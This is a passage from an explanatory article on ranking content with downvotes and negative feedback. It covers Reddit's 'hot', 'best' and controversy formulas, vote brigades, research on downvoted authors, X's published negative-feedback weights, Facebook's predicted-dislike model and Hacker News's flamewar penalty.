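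Miller tried to derive a better formula from what a visitor gains by seeing a post. Suppose a new post is worth +1 to a visitor who likes it and −1 to one who dislikes it, and a post the visitor has already seen is worth nothing. If visitors return at random times, at an average rate λ, the chance that a given visitor has not yet seen a post of age T is e^(−λT). The expected value of showing the post is then:

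(U − D) / (U + D + 2) × e^(−λT)

The 2 in the denominator comes from adding one imaginary upvote and one imaginary downvote, which steadies the estimate when there are few real votes. Taking logarithms gives nearly the same formula Reddit uses for posts with a positive net score, except that Reddit never divides by the total number of votes. Miller concludes that "hot" strongly favours posts that draw a lot of votes, even if many of them are negative.

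With the division, and leaving age aside, the disputed post in our example scores 0.06 and the unopposed one 0.995. If posts aged at the same rate as in Reddit's formula, the disputed post would have to be about 15 hours newer to rank equally.

| Score | 4,500 up, 4,000 down | 400 up, none down | Which ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upvotes only | 4,500 | 400 | Disputed |
| Net score | 500 | 400 | Disputed |
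| Share of upvotes | 0.53 | 1.00 | Unopposed |
| Lower bound, as in "best" | 0.52 | 0.996 | Unopposed |
| Vote term in "hot" | 2.70 | 2.60 | Disputed |
| Miller's expected value, same age | 0.06 | 0.995 | Unopposed |

The value of −1 for a disliked post is a choice that sets how heavily a downvote counts. If a disliked post merely wasted the visitor's time and was worth 0, the disputed post would score 0.53. If a bad experience did twice as much harm as a good one did good, a disliked post would be worth −2 and the disputed post would score −0.41, so a forum might not want to show it at all. Miller did not urge Reddit to switch immediately, because the model gives every liked post the same value, which would make exceptional posts disappear too fast.

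### What the votes leave out

A net score of zero can mean that readers are indifferent or that they are sharply divided. A comment with no votes, one with three votes each way and one with 4,000 each way all score zero. The lower bound gives them different scores of 0, 0.27 and 0.49, but it ranks the most disputed comment highest, because more votes make it more certain that about half of readers approve. A controversy flag is used to identify disputed comments.

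Votes also don't come with reasons. One person might downvote the refund advice about water bills because it names the wrong form, another might downvote the insulting post because it is cruel, and a third might downvote either one because they disagree with it. Each downvote takes one point off the score, whatever the reason. If most members of a group share a prejudice, they may well downvote the person who objects to it, and then subtracting downvotes makes the ranking worse.

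In *Downvotes & Dislikes Considered Harmful* (mcmillen.dev, 2021), a co-creator of Memegen, Google's internal meme-sharing site, lists four things a downvote there could mean: the post is offensive or illegal, it is a duplicate, it is off-topic, or the voter just doesn't like it. A moderator needs to deal with an offensive post quickly but can ignore one that a voter just doesn't like.

Most items never get enough downvotes for subtracting them to matter. *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2014) examined 42 million comments on four websites. Only about half of the comments had any votes, and about a tenth had ten or more. Downvotes made up between 5% and 18% of all votes, depending on the site.

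Downvotes are far rarer on Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit whose users are AI agents, programs that read, post and vote with little human direction. For *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected over four million posts from the forum's first eight months. Among posts with at least one comment, 86% had an upvote and only 1.3% had a downvote. Downvotes made up 0.31% of about 13.5 million votes, and longer discussions did not attract a larger share of them. Upvotes and net scores grew with the length of a discussion at almost the same rate. On a forum like this, net score is nearly the same as the upvote count, so subtracting downvotes will probably not filter out much for anyone who trains a model on it.

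### Early votes

The lower bound treats votes as independent opinions, but people can usually see how others have voted. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested the effect of this by randomly adding votes to comments on a social news site. One artificial upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised its final score by 25% on average. An artificial downvote had no lasting effect because other users corrected it.

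The average combines two opposite reactions. In a blog post about the experiment, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, Taylor (2013) explained that some people corrected the negative vote while others followed it, and that the two effects cancelled out over time.

Upvotes and downvotes did not cancel out on Reddit. For *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016), Glenski and Weninger ran a program for several months from September 2013 that randomly gave new posts and comments an upvote, a downvote or no vote. It recorded their scores four days later, excluding the artificial vote. The final sample had 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments.

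| Artificial vote | Average change in a post's final score | Average change in a comment's final score |
|---|---|---|
| One upvote | +11% | No significant change |
| One downvote | −5% | −37% |

A single downvote also cut a comment's chance of reaching a score of 2,000 by almost half. A few very high scores dominate averages like these, but downvoted comments still did significantly worse after the researchers removed the top 1% of scores.

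Downvotes may have had a lasting effect on Reddit, but not on the site in the earlier experiment, because the two sites ordered comments differently. According to Glenski and Weninger, the earlier site sorted only by time, so a comment with an unfair downvote stayed visible and people could correct its score. Reddit sorts by votes and by default displays only the top 200 comments, so fewer of the readers who might correct a downvote see the comment. This explanation is still a guess, because the experiments also differed in other ways, such as whether the site had a network of friends.

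Reddit introduced "best" partly to stop the earliest comments from staying at the top. *A decade later, Reddit's comment sorting still fails to do its job* argues that it hasn't worked. In the post's example, a comment that 85% of voters like needs about 25 votes before its bound gets close to that share. A late comment starts near the bottom, where few people see it, and may never get that many votes. The developers of Lemmy, an open-source alternative to Reddit, rejected the formula for the same reason, objecting that it ignores time.

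One remedy is to occasionally place comments with few votes near the top. The blog post favours Thompson sampling, which draws a random value for each comment from the range of upvote shares that its votes make plausible, then sorts comments by those values. The range is wide for a new comment, so it sometimes draws a high value and gets seen, but narrow for a comment with thousands of votes, so its position hardly changes.

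### Vote brigades

A vote brigade is a group of people who vote together to push an item up or, more often, to bury it. The formulas differ in how much power they give such a group. If ten people downvote a comment that has 100 upvotes and no downvotes, its net score falls from 100 to 90, and ten more upvotes restore it. Its lower bound falls from 0.98 to 0.87, and restoring it would take about 800 more upvotes.

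The Memegen essay claims that downvotes count for more than upvotes "no matter how you do the math", so long as most votes on a site are positive. That is wrong for net score, where each downvote cancels one upvote, but right for the lower bound. The extra weight on downvotes pushes the disputed comment down the page, but it also lets a handful of people push down a comment that nearly everyone likes. A site can't fully separate the two cases, because in both a minority of voters downvote the comment.

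An error in an older version of "hot" made brigading far easier. That version, which Coderwall reproduces, applied the sign s to the time term instead of the votes. Once a post's net score fell below zero, being newer lowered its hot score. In December 2013, eight years after the fixed starting date, a new post with a net score of −2 would have had a hot score of about −5,610, while a year-old post with a net score of 2 would have had about 4,909.

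Business Insider's *Two Programmers Claim Reddit's Voting Algorithm Is Flawed* reported that the programmer Ian Greenleaf drew attention to the problem at the time. A few quick downvotes could sink a new post before most people could see it, and the International Business Times noted that malicious users could censor content this way. By 2015 Reddit had corrected the formula by moving the sign to the votes, so a post at −10 loses only 12.5 hours' worth of freshness compared with a post at zero.

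Visible dislike counts also encourage brigades. In 2021 YouTube stopped displaying the counts but kept the dislike button. It said it wanted to reduce "dislike attacks", in which people see that a video has many dislikes and add their own regardless of its quality. *Gender Bias, Feedback, and Productivity* (Freimane, 2024) used the change to estimate how many dislikes had depended on the count being public.

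Before the change, women's videos got 43% more dislikes than men's. Afterwards, dislikes of women's videos fell by 57%, and the gap between women and men closed. Differences in topic don't seem to explain this. When Freimane adjusted for how many dislikes similar videos by men would have drawn, dislikes of women's videos still fell by 24% more than dislikes of men's. The fall was steepest among the most disliked videos, as one would expect if attacks were the cause. Freimane found no sign that the hostility moved into the comments.

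Women then produced 8.4% more videos relative to men, and demand for their videos rose by 15.5%. Freimane found no such change in Korea and Japan, where there had been no gender gap in dislikes. Hiding the count therefore looks like an easy improvement for anyone who uses dislikes in a score, because it keeps the signal and removes many of the votes that had little to do with the video.

### What downvoted authors do next

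Votes also affect the people who receive them, so a score that ranks existing content well could still make later content worse. The marketing researchers Varad Deolankar, Jessica Fong and S. Sriram followed 17,525 Reddit users for 61 days, collecting nearly two million comments and tracking each one's score for two weeks. *What happens when people get downvoted on Reddit?* (Dolan, 2026) describes their method.

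People who get more downvotes may simply post more, or post more provocatively. To get round this, the researchers used karma, a user's public total, which rises and falls with the votes they receive across Reddit. People pay most attention to the first digit of a number, so a fall from 101 to 99 feels larger than a fall from 102 to 100. The researchers compared users whose karma dropped by the same amount but whose first digit changed in some cases and not in others.

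Users with the more noticeable drop were more likely to post again. They posted more until their karma recovered, which suggests they were repairing their reputation. They also kept commenting in the communities that had downvoted them while trying new ones, so they showed no sign of retreating into groups that agreed with them.

To study tone, the researchers instead looked at comments whose score fell from positive to negative. They used Google's language-analysis software to measure the strength of feeling in the user's next comment on the same topic. According to the University of Michigan's *Tuning the tension*, which describes an earlier version of the study, the comparison group was the same user's other comments that lost points without changing sign. After a comment fell below zero, the user wrote about the topic less intensely. The abstract, reprinted in Lewis's *Selling Advice*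 (2026), limits this effect to users whose first comment was extreme.

Earlier evidence from Reddit was less encouraging. In its three most popular subreddits in October 2018, downvoted comments attracted more engagement than upvoted ones. For about one user in seven, the votes they received also predicted the sentiment of what they wrote next, with downvotes preceding negative sentiment. Downvotes may not have caused either pattern, since a provocative comment can draw both downvotes and replies, and a bad mood can outlast one comment.

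The most pessimistic findings come from Cheng and colleagues, who had the complete record of comments and votes from March 2012 to August 2013 on CNN, the political site Breitbart, the gaming site IGN and the Korean entertainment site Allkpop. They first asked 66 people how they would feel about getting various combinations of up to 20 upvotes and 20 downvotes. The share of votes that were upvotes explained 92% of the variation in the average answers, compared with 88% for net score and 41% for the number of upvotes alone. They therefore measured feedback by share, and counted a comment as negatively received if it had at least ten votes and its share was in the bottom quarter for its site.

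They then looked for pairs of authors who seemed alike until the vote:

1. They trained a model to predict a comment's share of upvotes from its words alone, and used the prediction as a measure of quality.
2. They paired a well-received comment with a badly received one of almost identical predicted quality. The two authors also had to have similar numbers of past posts and similar past votes, and to have written a similar number of words.
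3. They compared the predicted quality of each author's next three comments with that of the first one.

On CNN this produced 35,640 pairs. On all four sites, authors wrote worse comments after a bad reception, while a good reception made no consistent difference. The community also became harsher. On CNN, a downvoted author's later comments in the same thread got a share of upvotes 48 percentage points lower than predicted from their text alone.

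In a similar comparison of posting rates, downvoted authors posted about 30% more often than before, upvoted authors 20% more often, and authors who got no votes 15% less often. Downvoted authors were also the most likely to stay on the site. In the week after they were downvoted, a larger share of the votes they gave other people were downvotes. Cheng and colleagues suggest that ignoring bad comments might work better than downvoting them.

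### Explaining the disagreement

The studies agree that downvoted people posted more, both on Reddit and on all four comment sites. Similarly, Zhu, Khern-am-nuai and Yu found in *Negative Peer Feedback and User Content Generation* that reviewers on a restaurant review site were more likely to stay if they got negative feedback than if they got none. Downvoting hostile users will therefore probably keep them on a platform rather than drive them away.

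The studies disagree about what people write, perhaps partly because they measured different things. Cheng and colleagues counted a comment as worse if its words usually earn a smaller share of upvotes on that site. Deolankar and colleagues counted a comment as softer if it expressed less intense feeling about its topic. A user who replaces "this phone is garbage" with "this phone is not very good" has softened their tone without writing a better comment. People can also insult each other in calm language, and neither study measured hostility towards other people, which is what a ranking most needs to reduce.

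The studies also used different definitions of negative feedback. A comment could fall in the bottom quarter with 73% upvotes on CNN, and with 96% on Breitbart, where almost every comment was popular. Many of these commenters had received mostly upvotes. In the Reddit test of tone, the comment's score had fallen below zero, which is a much clearer sign of the community's disapproval.

Reputation could also matter. Fong expects the Reddit results to carry over to places where users have a reputation to protect, as they do with karma. People trying to win back points have a reason to write more agreeably. Cheng and colleagues studied votes on single comments and did not examine running totals like karma.

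Politics is a weaker explanation, because quality also fell on the gaming and entertainment sites in the older study. Two of that study's other sites did carry a lot of political argument, and the University of Michigan's account leaves open whether users would soften on heated subjects such as politics, religion and sport.

Both designs have gaps. The older one depends on a model that was poor at judging quality. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.22 with the real share of upvotes and explained a quarter of the variation in people's ratings of 171 sampled comments. If a comment got downvotes for sarcasm or a false claim that the model missed, its author may already have been writing badly before anyone voted. Cheng and colleagues did not think quarrels explained their results, because the decline continued in other threads and the same voters rarely followed an author around.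 That argues against a quarrel in one thread, but a person in a bad mood all evening could still write worse comments across several threads.

The Reddit test compares each user with themselves, so it doesn't need to assume that two strangers are alike. But it includes only people who returned to the same topic, and people who dropped it may have reacted differently. Very intense comments also tend to be followed by milder ones whatever the votes, and the comparison accounts for this only if the other comments started out just as intense.

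The evidence that downvotes calm people down seems a little stronger than the evidence that they make people write worse, at least on a site where users' reputations are visible. It is not strong enough to justify adding downvotes for that purpose alone. An experiment that assigned downvotes at random and tracked how the recipients wrote afterward would settle more. This is possible, since the experiments on early votes already assigned downvotes at random, but they tracked the comments and not the people who wrote them.

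### The case for having no downvote button

The Memegen essay calls adding downvotes "my single greatest mistake". It argues that small groups can use them to silence people, often because of who those people are, and that newcomers whose first post gets a hostile reception may never come back. It also argues that other tools handle each kind of bad content better, such as moderators for offensive posts and an automatic notice for duplicates. People who merely dislike a post can ignore it. The essay proposes ranking posts by the upvotes they received in the past hour, day or month.

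The finding that downvoted authors stay longer is weak evidence against the argument about newcomers, because the matched authors on CNN had already written about 600 posts on average, and a first-time poster may feel differently. Freimane's results on YouTube support the essay's concern about people who attract attacks, since women made more videos once the attacks subsided.

*Fewer Reviews but Better Content* (Yu, Yin and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) compares reviews on a restaurant review site from just before and just after it disabled downvotes. Users wrote fewer reviews, but the reviews were better. The number fell most among long-standing reviewers, while quality improved mainly among reviewers with few followers, who may have been trying harder to stand out. Because this is a before-and-after comparison, anything else that happened at the same time could have contributed.

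Evidence from Reddit, where moderators could hide the downvote button in their own communities, is weaker. *Effects of Hiding Downvote Button on Commenting*, an anonymous draft, followed 21 subreddits that hid the button and found about 24% fewer comments per post afterwards. The researchers had expected more comments because they thought people who could not downvote would argue instead. The comments contained slightly less negative and slightly less positive language, with no clear change in the balance. The test is rough because users could switch the button back on.

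Fewer comments need not be a loss if the missing ones were quarrels, but neither study shows that they were. The site certainly loses information about what people disliked. With no downvotes to subtract, the comment that 4,000 people disliked beats the one that nobody disliked by 4,500 to 400, and the ranking rewards attention again. A site that removes the button therefore needs another way to record objections. Separate buttons for separate complaints would do this, and would also record whether a reader found a post false, abusive or dull.

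## Weighting predicted hides, mutes, blocks and reports

X and Facebook rank posts without a public downvote and collect negative feedback through private controls instead. Few viewers use these controls on any one post, so a simple count would be zero for most of what people see.

A platform gives predicted hides, mutes, blocks and reports negative weights in the ranking formula. It predicts them in the same way as likes and replies. Because the model learns from similar users, it can estimate the chance that a viewer will mute an author even if that viewer has never muted anyone.

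### X's published weights

Twitter first published its weights in 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us* welcomed the high weight on predicted negative feedback, because people could improve their feeds by spending a little time teaching the algorithm what they didn't want. It added that more explicit controls would be far better.

X's January 2026 code release named four negative actions: "not interested", mute, block and report (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*). The working weights followed on 13 August 2026. Antipov (2026) gives them in full in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article for a Russian security news site. Social Media Today gives the same figures in rounded form, based on a Business Insider reporter's reading of the code.

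The 2023 weights for likes and replies below come from *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, and those for negative feedback and reports come from PostEverywhere, which credits Twitter's documentation.

| Predicted action | Weight in 2023 | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Quote | no separate weight | 5 |
| Not interested | −74 (one weight shared with mute and block) | −43.2 |
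| Mute the author | −74 (shared) | −58.8 |
| Block the author | −74 (shared) | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

X seems to have reduced the penalties, but it cut the reply weight proportionally more. A report weighed 27 times as much as a reply in 2023 and 47 times as much in August 2026. For "not interested", the ratio rose from 5.5 to 8.6. These ratios are only a rough guide, because X also replaced the model whose predictions the weights multiply.

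The weights keep changing. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick's commentary on the early December 2026 release, reports that the weight on "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72 in four steps since August, while the weights on mute, block and report had stayed the same. The weight on a like had also risen, from 0.5 to 0.708, so "not interested" went from 86 times the weight of a like to 79 times, although Mick presents the change as a tougher penalty.

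Outsiders can read these numbers but can't confirm that X's servers use them. The 2023 release was even harder to interpret because parts of the ranking code meant little without the models, data and parameters, as NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics pointed out. The 2026 release includes the parameters and the code that trains and runs the model, although Mick found at least one switch that X has not made public.

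### Why one report does not cancel 468 likes

Soon after the August release, people divided 234 by 0.5 and claimed that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a comment to the code the next day to correct them. The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not the number of likes or reports a post already has.

According to the comment, the weight is so large because a report is, on average, more than a thousand times less likely than a like. Suppose a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, which is exactly a thousand times smaller. The like term adds 0.025 to the score and the report term subtracts about 0.012, less than half as much. If a report had a weight of −0.5, it would subtract only 0.000025, which would hardly ever change the order of two posts.

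Milli and colleagues' rule, which sets the best weight at value-faithfulness divided by the variance of the prediction error, also tends to give rare actions large weights. If reports are a thousand times rarer than likes but just as informative, their value-faithfulness is about a thousand times smaller. If the model's typical error shrinks in proportion, the variance is a million times smaller, so a report should weigh a thousand times as much as a like, about twice X's ratio of 468.

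The weights depend partly on how often people take each action, so they don't measure how badly a viewer reacted. A block has about half the weight of a mute, even though blocking someone seems a stronger rejection. If people on X block more often than they mute, the block term could still subtract as much overall as the mute term.

An actual report has an indirect effect. It gives the model another example to learn from, which can raise the predicted chance of a report for that viewer and people who behave like them.

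### The same insult, two viewers

Suppose X's model scores the post that insulted neighbours who can't fill in a form. It predicts that two viewers are equally likely to like, reply to and quote the post, but that one is much more likely to object to it. This example uses invented probabilities and the weights from August 2026, and leaves out blocks for simplicity.

| Predicted action | Weight | Chance, offended viewer | Effect on score | Chance, amused viewer | Effect on score |
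|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 5% | +0.025 | 5% | +0.025 |
| Reply | 5 | 4% | +0.200 | 4% | +0.200 |
| Quote | 5 | 0.5% | +0.025 | 0.5% | +0.025 |
| Not interested | −43.2 | 0.4% | −0.173 | 0.1% | −0.043 |
| Mute | −58.8 | 0.1% | −0.059 | 0.02% | −0.012 |
| Report | −234 | 0.04% | −0.094 | 0.01% | −0.023 |
| **Total** | | | **−0.08** | | **+0.17** |

Without the negative weights, the post would score 0.25 for both viewers. With them, it disappears from the offended viewer's feed but may still appear in the amused viewer's. This does little for the neighbours the post insults, because people who enjoy the insult can still see it.

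The result depends on very small probabilities. If the model put the offended viewer's chance of tapping "not interested" at 0.2% instead of 0.4%, the score would be +0.01. A platform therefore needs its predictions of rare events to be accurate in absolute terms. A model that correctly ranks viewers by how likely they are to object could still get the total badly wrong.

The score also depends on what offended people do. Suppose this viewer likes to argue, and the model predicts a 6% chance of a reply. The higher chance of a reply adds 0.10, which raises the score to about +0.02. Epstein and colleagues proposed this effect to explain the mismatch between X's ranking and its users' values.

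Under the 2023 weights, the same predictions would have given the post a score of about +0.05 for the offended viewer, because the large reply weight would have outweighed the penalties. That formula also had a weight of 75 for a reply that the post's author engages with, so an author who fought back could have raised the score further.

#### Changing what a reply is worth

X has since adjusted the reply term in two ways. The first is the July 2026 boost for friends' posts, which Nikita Bier put at 15-fold in his response to 404 Media. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026), a walk-through of the code published in August, describes a smaller boost. When the viewer and the author follow each other, X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, which makes the weight four times as large. The boost applies only to original posts, not to replies or reposts.

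If a friend had written the insult and the predictions were otherwise the same, the offended viewer's score would be +0.52. The boost may well have reduced ragebait from strangers, since friends' posts now outrank it, but it makes negative feedback much less effective against a hostile friend.

In the second change, X's AI system, Grok, labels posts that seem designed to draw replies. Mick quotes X's description of the effect: "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post in the Home timeline." In the example, removing the reply term would lower the score to −0.28 for the offended viewer and −0.03 for the amused one, so neither would be likely to see the post. Mick thinks the rule is active but could not confirm it, because the final switch is not in the public code. Grok might also miss an insult that doesn't obviously ask for a reply.

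### When halving a score changes nothing

X makes several adjustments after it adds up the terms. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75, and it gives repeated posts by one author progressively smaller multipliers, down to 0.25. These discounts would move a post with a negative score up instead of down, since multiplying −0.08 by 0.25, for example, gives −0.02.

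The code avoids this by first mapping all negative totals to a narrow range just above zero. Posts in that range keep their relative order but rank below those with positive totals. X selects only 50 posts from a few thousand candidates and shows 35 of them, so a post in that range will seldom appear.

Facebook's formula boosted posts that drew strong reactions, including the angry emoji, and some staff warned that this would favour controversial content. According to Nieman Lab's (2021) summary of the Washington Post's reporting on leaked documents, managers had a mixed record of responding, and even the countermeasures they adopted fell short.

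As one countermeasure, Facebook halved the score of any post its systems judged likely to be harmful. But scores had no upper limit, so a viral post could lose half its score and still rank first. Suppose the ordinary posts in a feed score between 50 and 200, and a viral falsehood scores 1,000. Halving its score to 500 still leaves it well ahead of the rest. To get it below 200, Facebook would have to remove more than 80% of its score. The penalty would therefore push down posts that few people were going to see anyway, but leave the fastest-spreading ones at the top of the feed.

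A designer can fix this by capping scores before applying the penalty. With a cap of 200, the viral post would fall to 100 and land among the ordinary posts. The designer can also move a suspect post down a number of places, or below all the others, whatever its score. Subtracting a fixed amount would not help, since taking 100 points from a score of 1,000 lowers it even less than halving it would.

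The same test applies to a proportional cut that Mick found in X's December code. The cut, which X has built but not switched on, would take 70% off the score of a stranger's post if its reposts exceed 7% of its likes, or if it draws an unusually high number of link clicks. X's name for this measure is "negativity", although neither signal records whether anyone disliked the post. A score of 0.25 would fall to 0.075, and whether that keeps the post out of a feed depends on what else is available to the viewer.

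### Facebook's predicted-dislike model

The best public evidence that predicted disapproval improves a feed comes from internal Facebook documents that Cunningham and colleagues summarise. In 2022 Facebook found that people used only about one negative reaction for every 200 positive ones. It still trained a model to predict dislike, using lightweight feedback such as taps on the small X in the corner of each post, and added the prediction to its ranking.

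Facebook compared people whose feeds used the model with a control group:

| Measure | Change with the predicted-dislike model |
|---|---|
| Users say a post is worth their time | +3.3% |
| Users say it helps them understand political issues | +3.9% |
| Users say it leads to useful political discussions | +4.3% |
| Prevalence of viral inflammatory content | −8% to −10% |

These are useful gains from such a sparse signal. The survey answers check the result against something other than clicks, and they suggest that the model didn't simply remove posts that people found uncomfortable but worth reading. Even so, at least nine-tenths of the viral inflammatory content remained. The summary gives no figures for time spent on Facebook or return visits, so it is hard to tell whether the change hurt the company's business.

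Facebook also tried combining negative reactions by author. When the people who objected to an account's posts were diverse, their reactions identified low-quality content, and using them changed answers to questions such as "is this high quality" by more than 2%. A score attached to an author can affect everyone who might see the author's posts, including people who enjoy them, so it addresses a weakness of the personalised penalty in the water-bills example. Requiring objections from diverse people should also make it harder for one faction to bury an author it dislikes.

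Other platforms at the workshop similarly found that negative feedback, though sparse, could be as useful as likes and comments for predicting an item's quality or how people would answer a survey about it.

Neither result necessarily describes Facebook today. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, states that the feed's models and input signals change frequently.

### How few people use the controls

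On most of the platforms represented at the workshop, no more than a few percent of people used any ranking control other than following accounts. Research on Twitter in 2022 found that between 1% and 10% of users opted out of the algorithmic feed, which is about the simplest choice a platform can offer.

People may leave a setting alone even when they would be happy with the alternative. Meta found that when users had to choose to hide like counts, 0.72% did so. When it hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. Young people surveyed by Meta found it "overwhelming" to try to change their notification settings. The absence of a hide or a mute is therefore poor evidence that someone was content with a post.

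A model can fill some of the gap by generalising from people who give feedback, but those people may be unusual. If most of the users who tap "not interested" are experienced and confident with settings, the model will learn their dislikes best. A newcomer who scrolls past an insult in disgust leaves no negative signal, and may add to the post's viewing time. Item surveys have an advantage here because a platform can survey a random sample of viewers.

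Platforms can also make the controls easier to use by introducing them when someone joins, prompting people during a session, or putting the control on every item. One platform told the workshop that such measures could raise participation as much as tenfold. Some Facebook staff evidently thought this worthwhile, since Gizmodo's index of the leaked documents lists an internal proposal called "Providing Negative Feedback Should Be Easy".

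But when people give more feedback, the same weights have a larger effect. Suppose X made "not interested" more prominent and taps rose tenfold with no change in how people felt about posts. Once the model had learned the new rate, the offended viewer's predicted chance of tapping it would rise from 0.4% to 4%, and that term alone would subtract 1.73 instead of 0.17. The amused viewer's would subtract 0.43, enough to sink the post for that viewer too. A team that redesigns a button therefore has to adjust its weight, or harmless posts that a few people find dull could disappear along with the hostile ones.

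### Strategic reporting

Some people report content they object to for reasons other than its quality. A 2019 study by Burrell, Kahn and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found Twitter users reporting or dismissing posts to benefit themselves, their account, or a topic or cause. A group that does this together is a kind of vote brigade, and the large negative weight on reports seems to encourage it.

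X's formula offers some protection against coordinated reporting, because it doesn't subtract 234 for each report. According to Antipov, who cites comments in the code, a negative reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly. It also counts for ranking only if the post appeared in the person's home feed. If members of a chat group share a link, open the post directly and all report it, their reports should not have the same effect as reports from people who saw the post in their home feeds.

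Social Media Today goes further and says the penalties apply only to the viewer who is likely to object. That is true of each calculation, but mass reporting can still affect other viewers because the reports can change predictions for similar people. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* also notes that coordinated reports could affect moderation and safety systems outside the ranking formula. Members of a brigade could also get around the home-feed rule by following their target, waiting for the posts to appear in their feeds, and reporting them there.

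Platforms can also cap the influence of reports, so that the thousandth report in an hour has no further effect. They can normalise each person's feedback, so that someone who reports fifty posts a day has less influence per report than someone who reports one a month. Some have explored giving each user a trust score, based for instance on how often moderators agreed with that user's past reports. A report from a trusted user can then lower a post at once, while one from an unknown user waits for a human reviewer. Trust scores can also help identify people who take part in brigades.

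Each of these measures can also weaken sincere complaints. A cap treats a thousand people who are independently appalled by a threat the same way as a coordinated campaign. Normalising reduces the influence of anyone who receives a lot of abuse and reports all of it. A trust score based on moderators' past decisions will repeat their mistakes, so if they have tended to dismiss complaints from a minority group, its members' later complaints will carry less weight.

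LinkedIn is more cautious with some reports. It announced in 2023 that it uses them to order the queue for human review, so that moderators see the most urgent posts first. A false report then wastes a moderator's time but doesn't bury the post by itself. The drawback is that a hostile post can keep spreading until a moderator reviews it.

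## Penalising controversy: split votes and overheated threads

A net score doesn't show how much a comment or story has divided its readers. Reddit automatically checks for votes that split nearly evenly. Hacker News, a technology forum owned by the startup investor Y Combinator, automatically checks for stories with more comments than upvotes.

### Reddit's controversy flag

Jasser, Scheinert and colleagues (2020), in *Controversial Information Spreads Faster and Further in Reddit*, give the rule for the flag, which they found in an archive of Reddit's code. If U is the number of upvotes and D the number of downvotes, a comment gets the flag when:

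U + D ≥ 7 and 0.4 < U / (U + D) < 0.6

A comment with 4 upvotes and 3 downvotes gets the flag because its upvote share is 0.57. One with 600 upvotes and 390 downvotes has a share of 0.61, so it doesn't get the flag, despite having far more downvotes. Reddit displays the flag as a small dagger beside the comment and doesn't change the net score.

With so few votes, chance plays a large part. Suppose 80% of the people who might vote on a comment like it, and the first seven voters are a random draw from them. Their votes have a 14% chance of splitting 4–3 one way or the other, which is enough for the flag. A comment that divides readers evenly has a 55% chance of being flagged at seven votes but only 27% at eight, because a 4–4 tie is then the only split inside the limits. The flag is much more reliable at a hundred votes, when the evenly divisive comment is flagged about 94% of the time and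 the popular one almost never.

Anyone who turns the flag into a penalty, as the chatbot metric EnDex does, has reason to require more than seven votes, because a mistaken penalty can hide a good comment, whereas a mistaken dagger does little harm. A higher minimum would make fewer comments eligible for the penalty, since only about a tenth of the comments that Cheng and colleagues examined had even ten votes.

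### Reddit's "controversial" sort

Reddit also lets readers sort by controversy, using a formula that jan-krueger, in *Reddit's Score*, rewrites in the programming language Java:

controversy = (U + D)^(smaller side / larger side)

The smaller side is the lower of U and D, and the result is zero if either is zero. With 100 upvotes and 90 downvotes, the exponent is 0.9 and the result is 190^0.9, or about 112. With 1,000 upvotes and 100 downvotes, the exponent is only 0.1, so 1,100 votes produce a result of about 2.

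| Votes | Upvote share | Flag | "Controversial" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 up, 3 down | 0.57 | Yes | 4.3 |
| 600 up, 390 down | 0.61 | No | 89 |
| 100 up, 90 down | 0.53 | Yes | 112 |
| 1,000 up, 100 down | 0.91 | No | 2.0 |
| 4,500 up, 4,000 down | 0.53 | Yes | 3,110 |
| 400 up, none down | 1.00 | No | 0 |

The two measures can give different results. The comment with 600 upvotes and 390 downvotes has no flag, but its score in the sort is about twenty times that of the flagged comment with seven votes. The sort has no cutoffs and gives more weight to disputes among more people, so it is the better guide to how many readers a comment has divided.

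### Hacker News: more comments than votes

Hacker News readers can't downvote stories, so the site can't measure split votes on them. Its software instead compares the number of comments with the number of upvotes, on the theory that people who comment on a story without upvoting it may be there to object.

The site has published a version of its code, but Shirriff (2009), in *Inside the news.yc ranking formula*, pointed out that the staff can change the ranking while the server is running, so the published version may not match the live one. In November 2013 Shirriff tested this by recording the top 60 stories every minute. The formula was:

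score = (votes − 1)^0.8 / (age in hours + 2)^1.8 × penalties

Most stories appeared where the formula would put them without any penalty. When one ranked much lower, the scores of the stories around it showed roughly how large its penalty was. The controversy penalty turned out to differ from the published one:

| | Published code | Live site in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of comments | 21 | 40 |
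| Other condition | More comments than upvotes | More comments than upvotes |
| Score multiplied by | (votes / comments)² | Probably (votes / comments)³ |

A story with 30 votes has no penalty at 39 comments, but the fortieth comment multiplies its score by (30/40)³, or 0.42. That has the same effect as cutting its votes from 30 to about 11. Ten more upvotes would remove the penalty, because the story would then have as many votes as comments.

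Shirriff saw a story about Google's Chromebook laptops fall from 5th place to 22nd the moment it reached 40 comments. His article ended by advising readers not to comment on a story that already had more comments than votes, since doing so might push it down the rankings. A few people who want a story to disappear can use the same rule, pushing the story over the limit by arguing with each other in the comments.

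Hacker News almost certainly still applies some version of the penalty. Its list of ranking factors includes "software which demotes overheated discussions", and the site's moderator, who posts as dang, confirmed in 2020 that a "flamewar detector" had demoted a thread. In January 2026, a user complained in the thread *Stories removed from the Hacker News Front Page, updated in real time* (akyuu, 2026) that busy threads still vanish from the front page this way. The site doesn't publish its current limits, so Shirriff's numbers may be out of date.

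### Promoting, demoting or sparing disputed posts

Sites that detect disputes handle them differently. Hacker News ranks disputed stories lower. *What Is Reddit?* explains that Reddit has an optional sort that puts them first.

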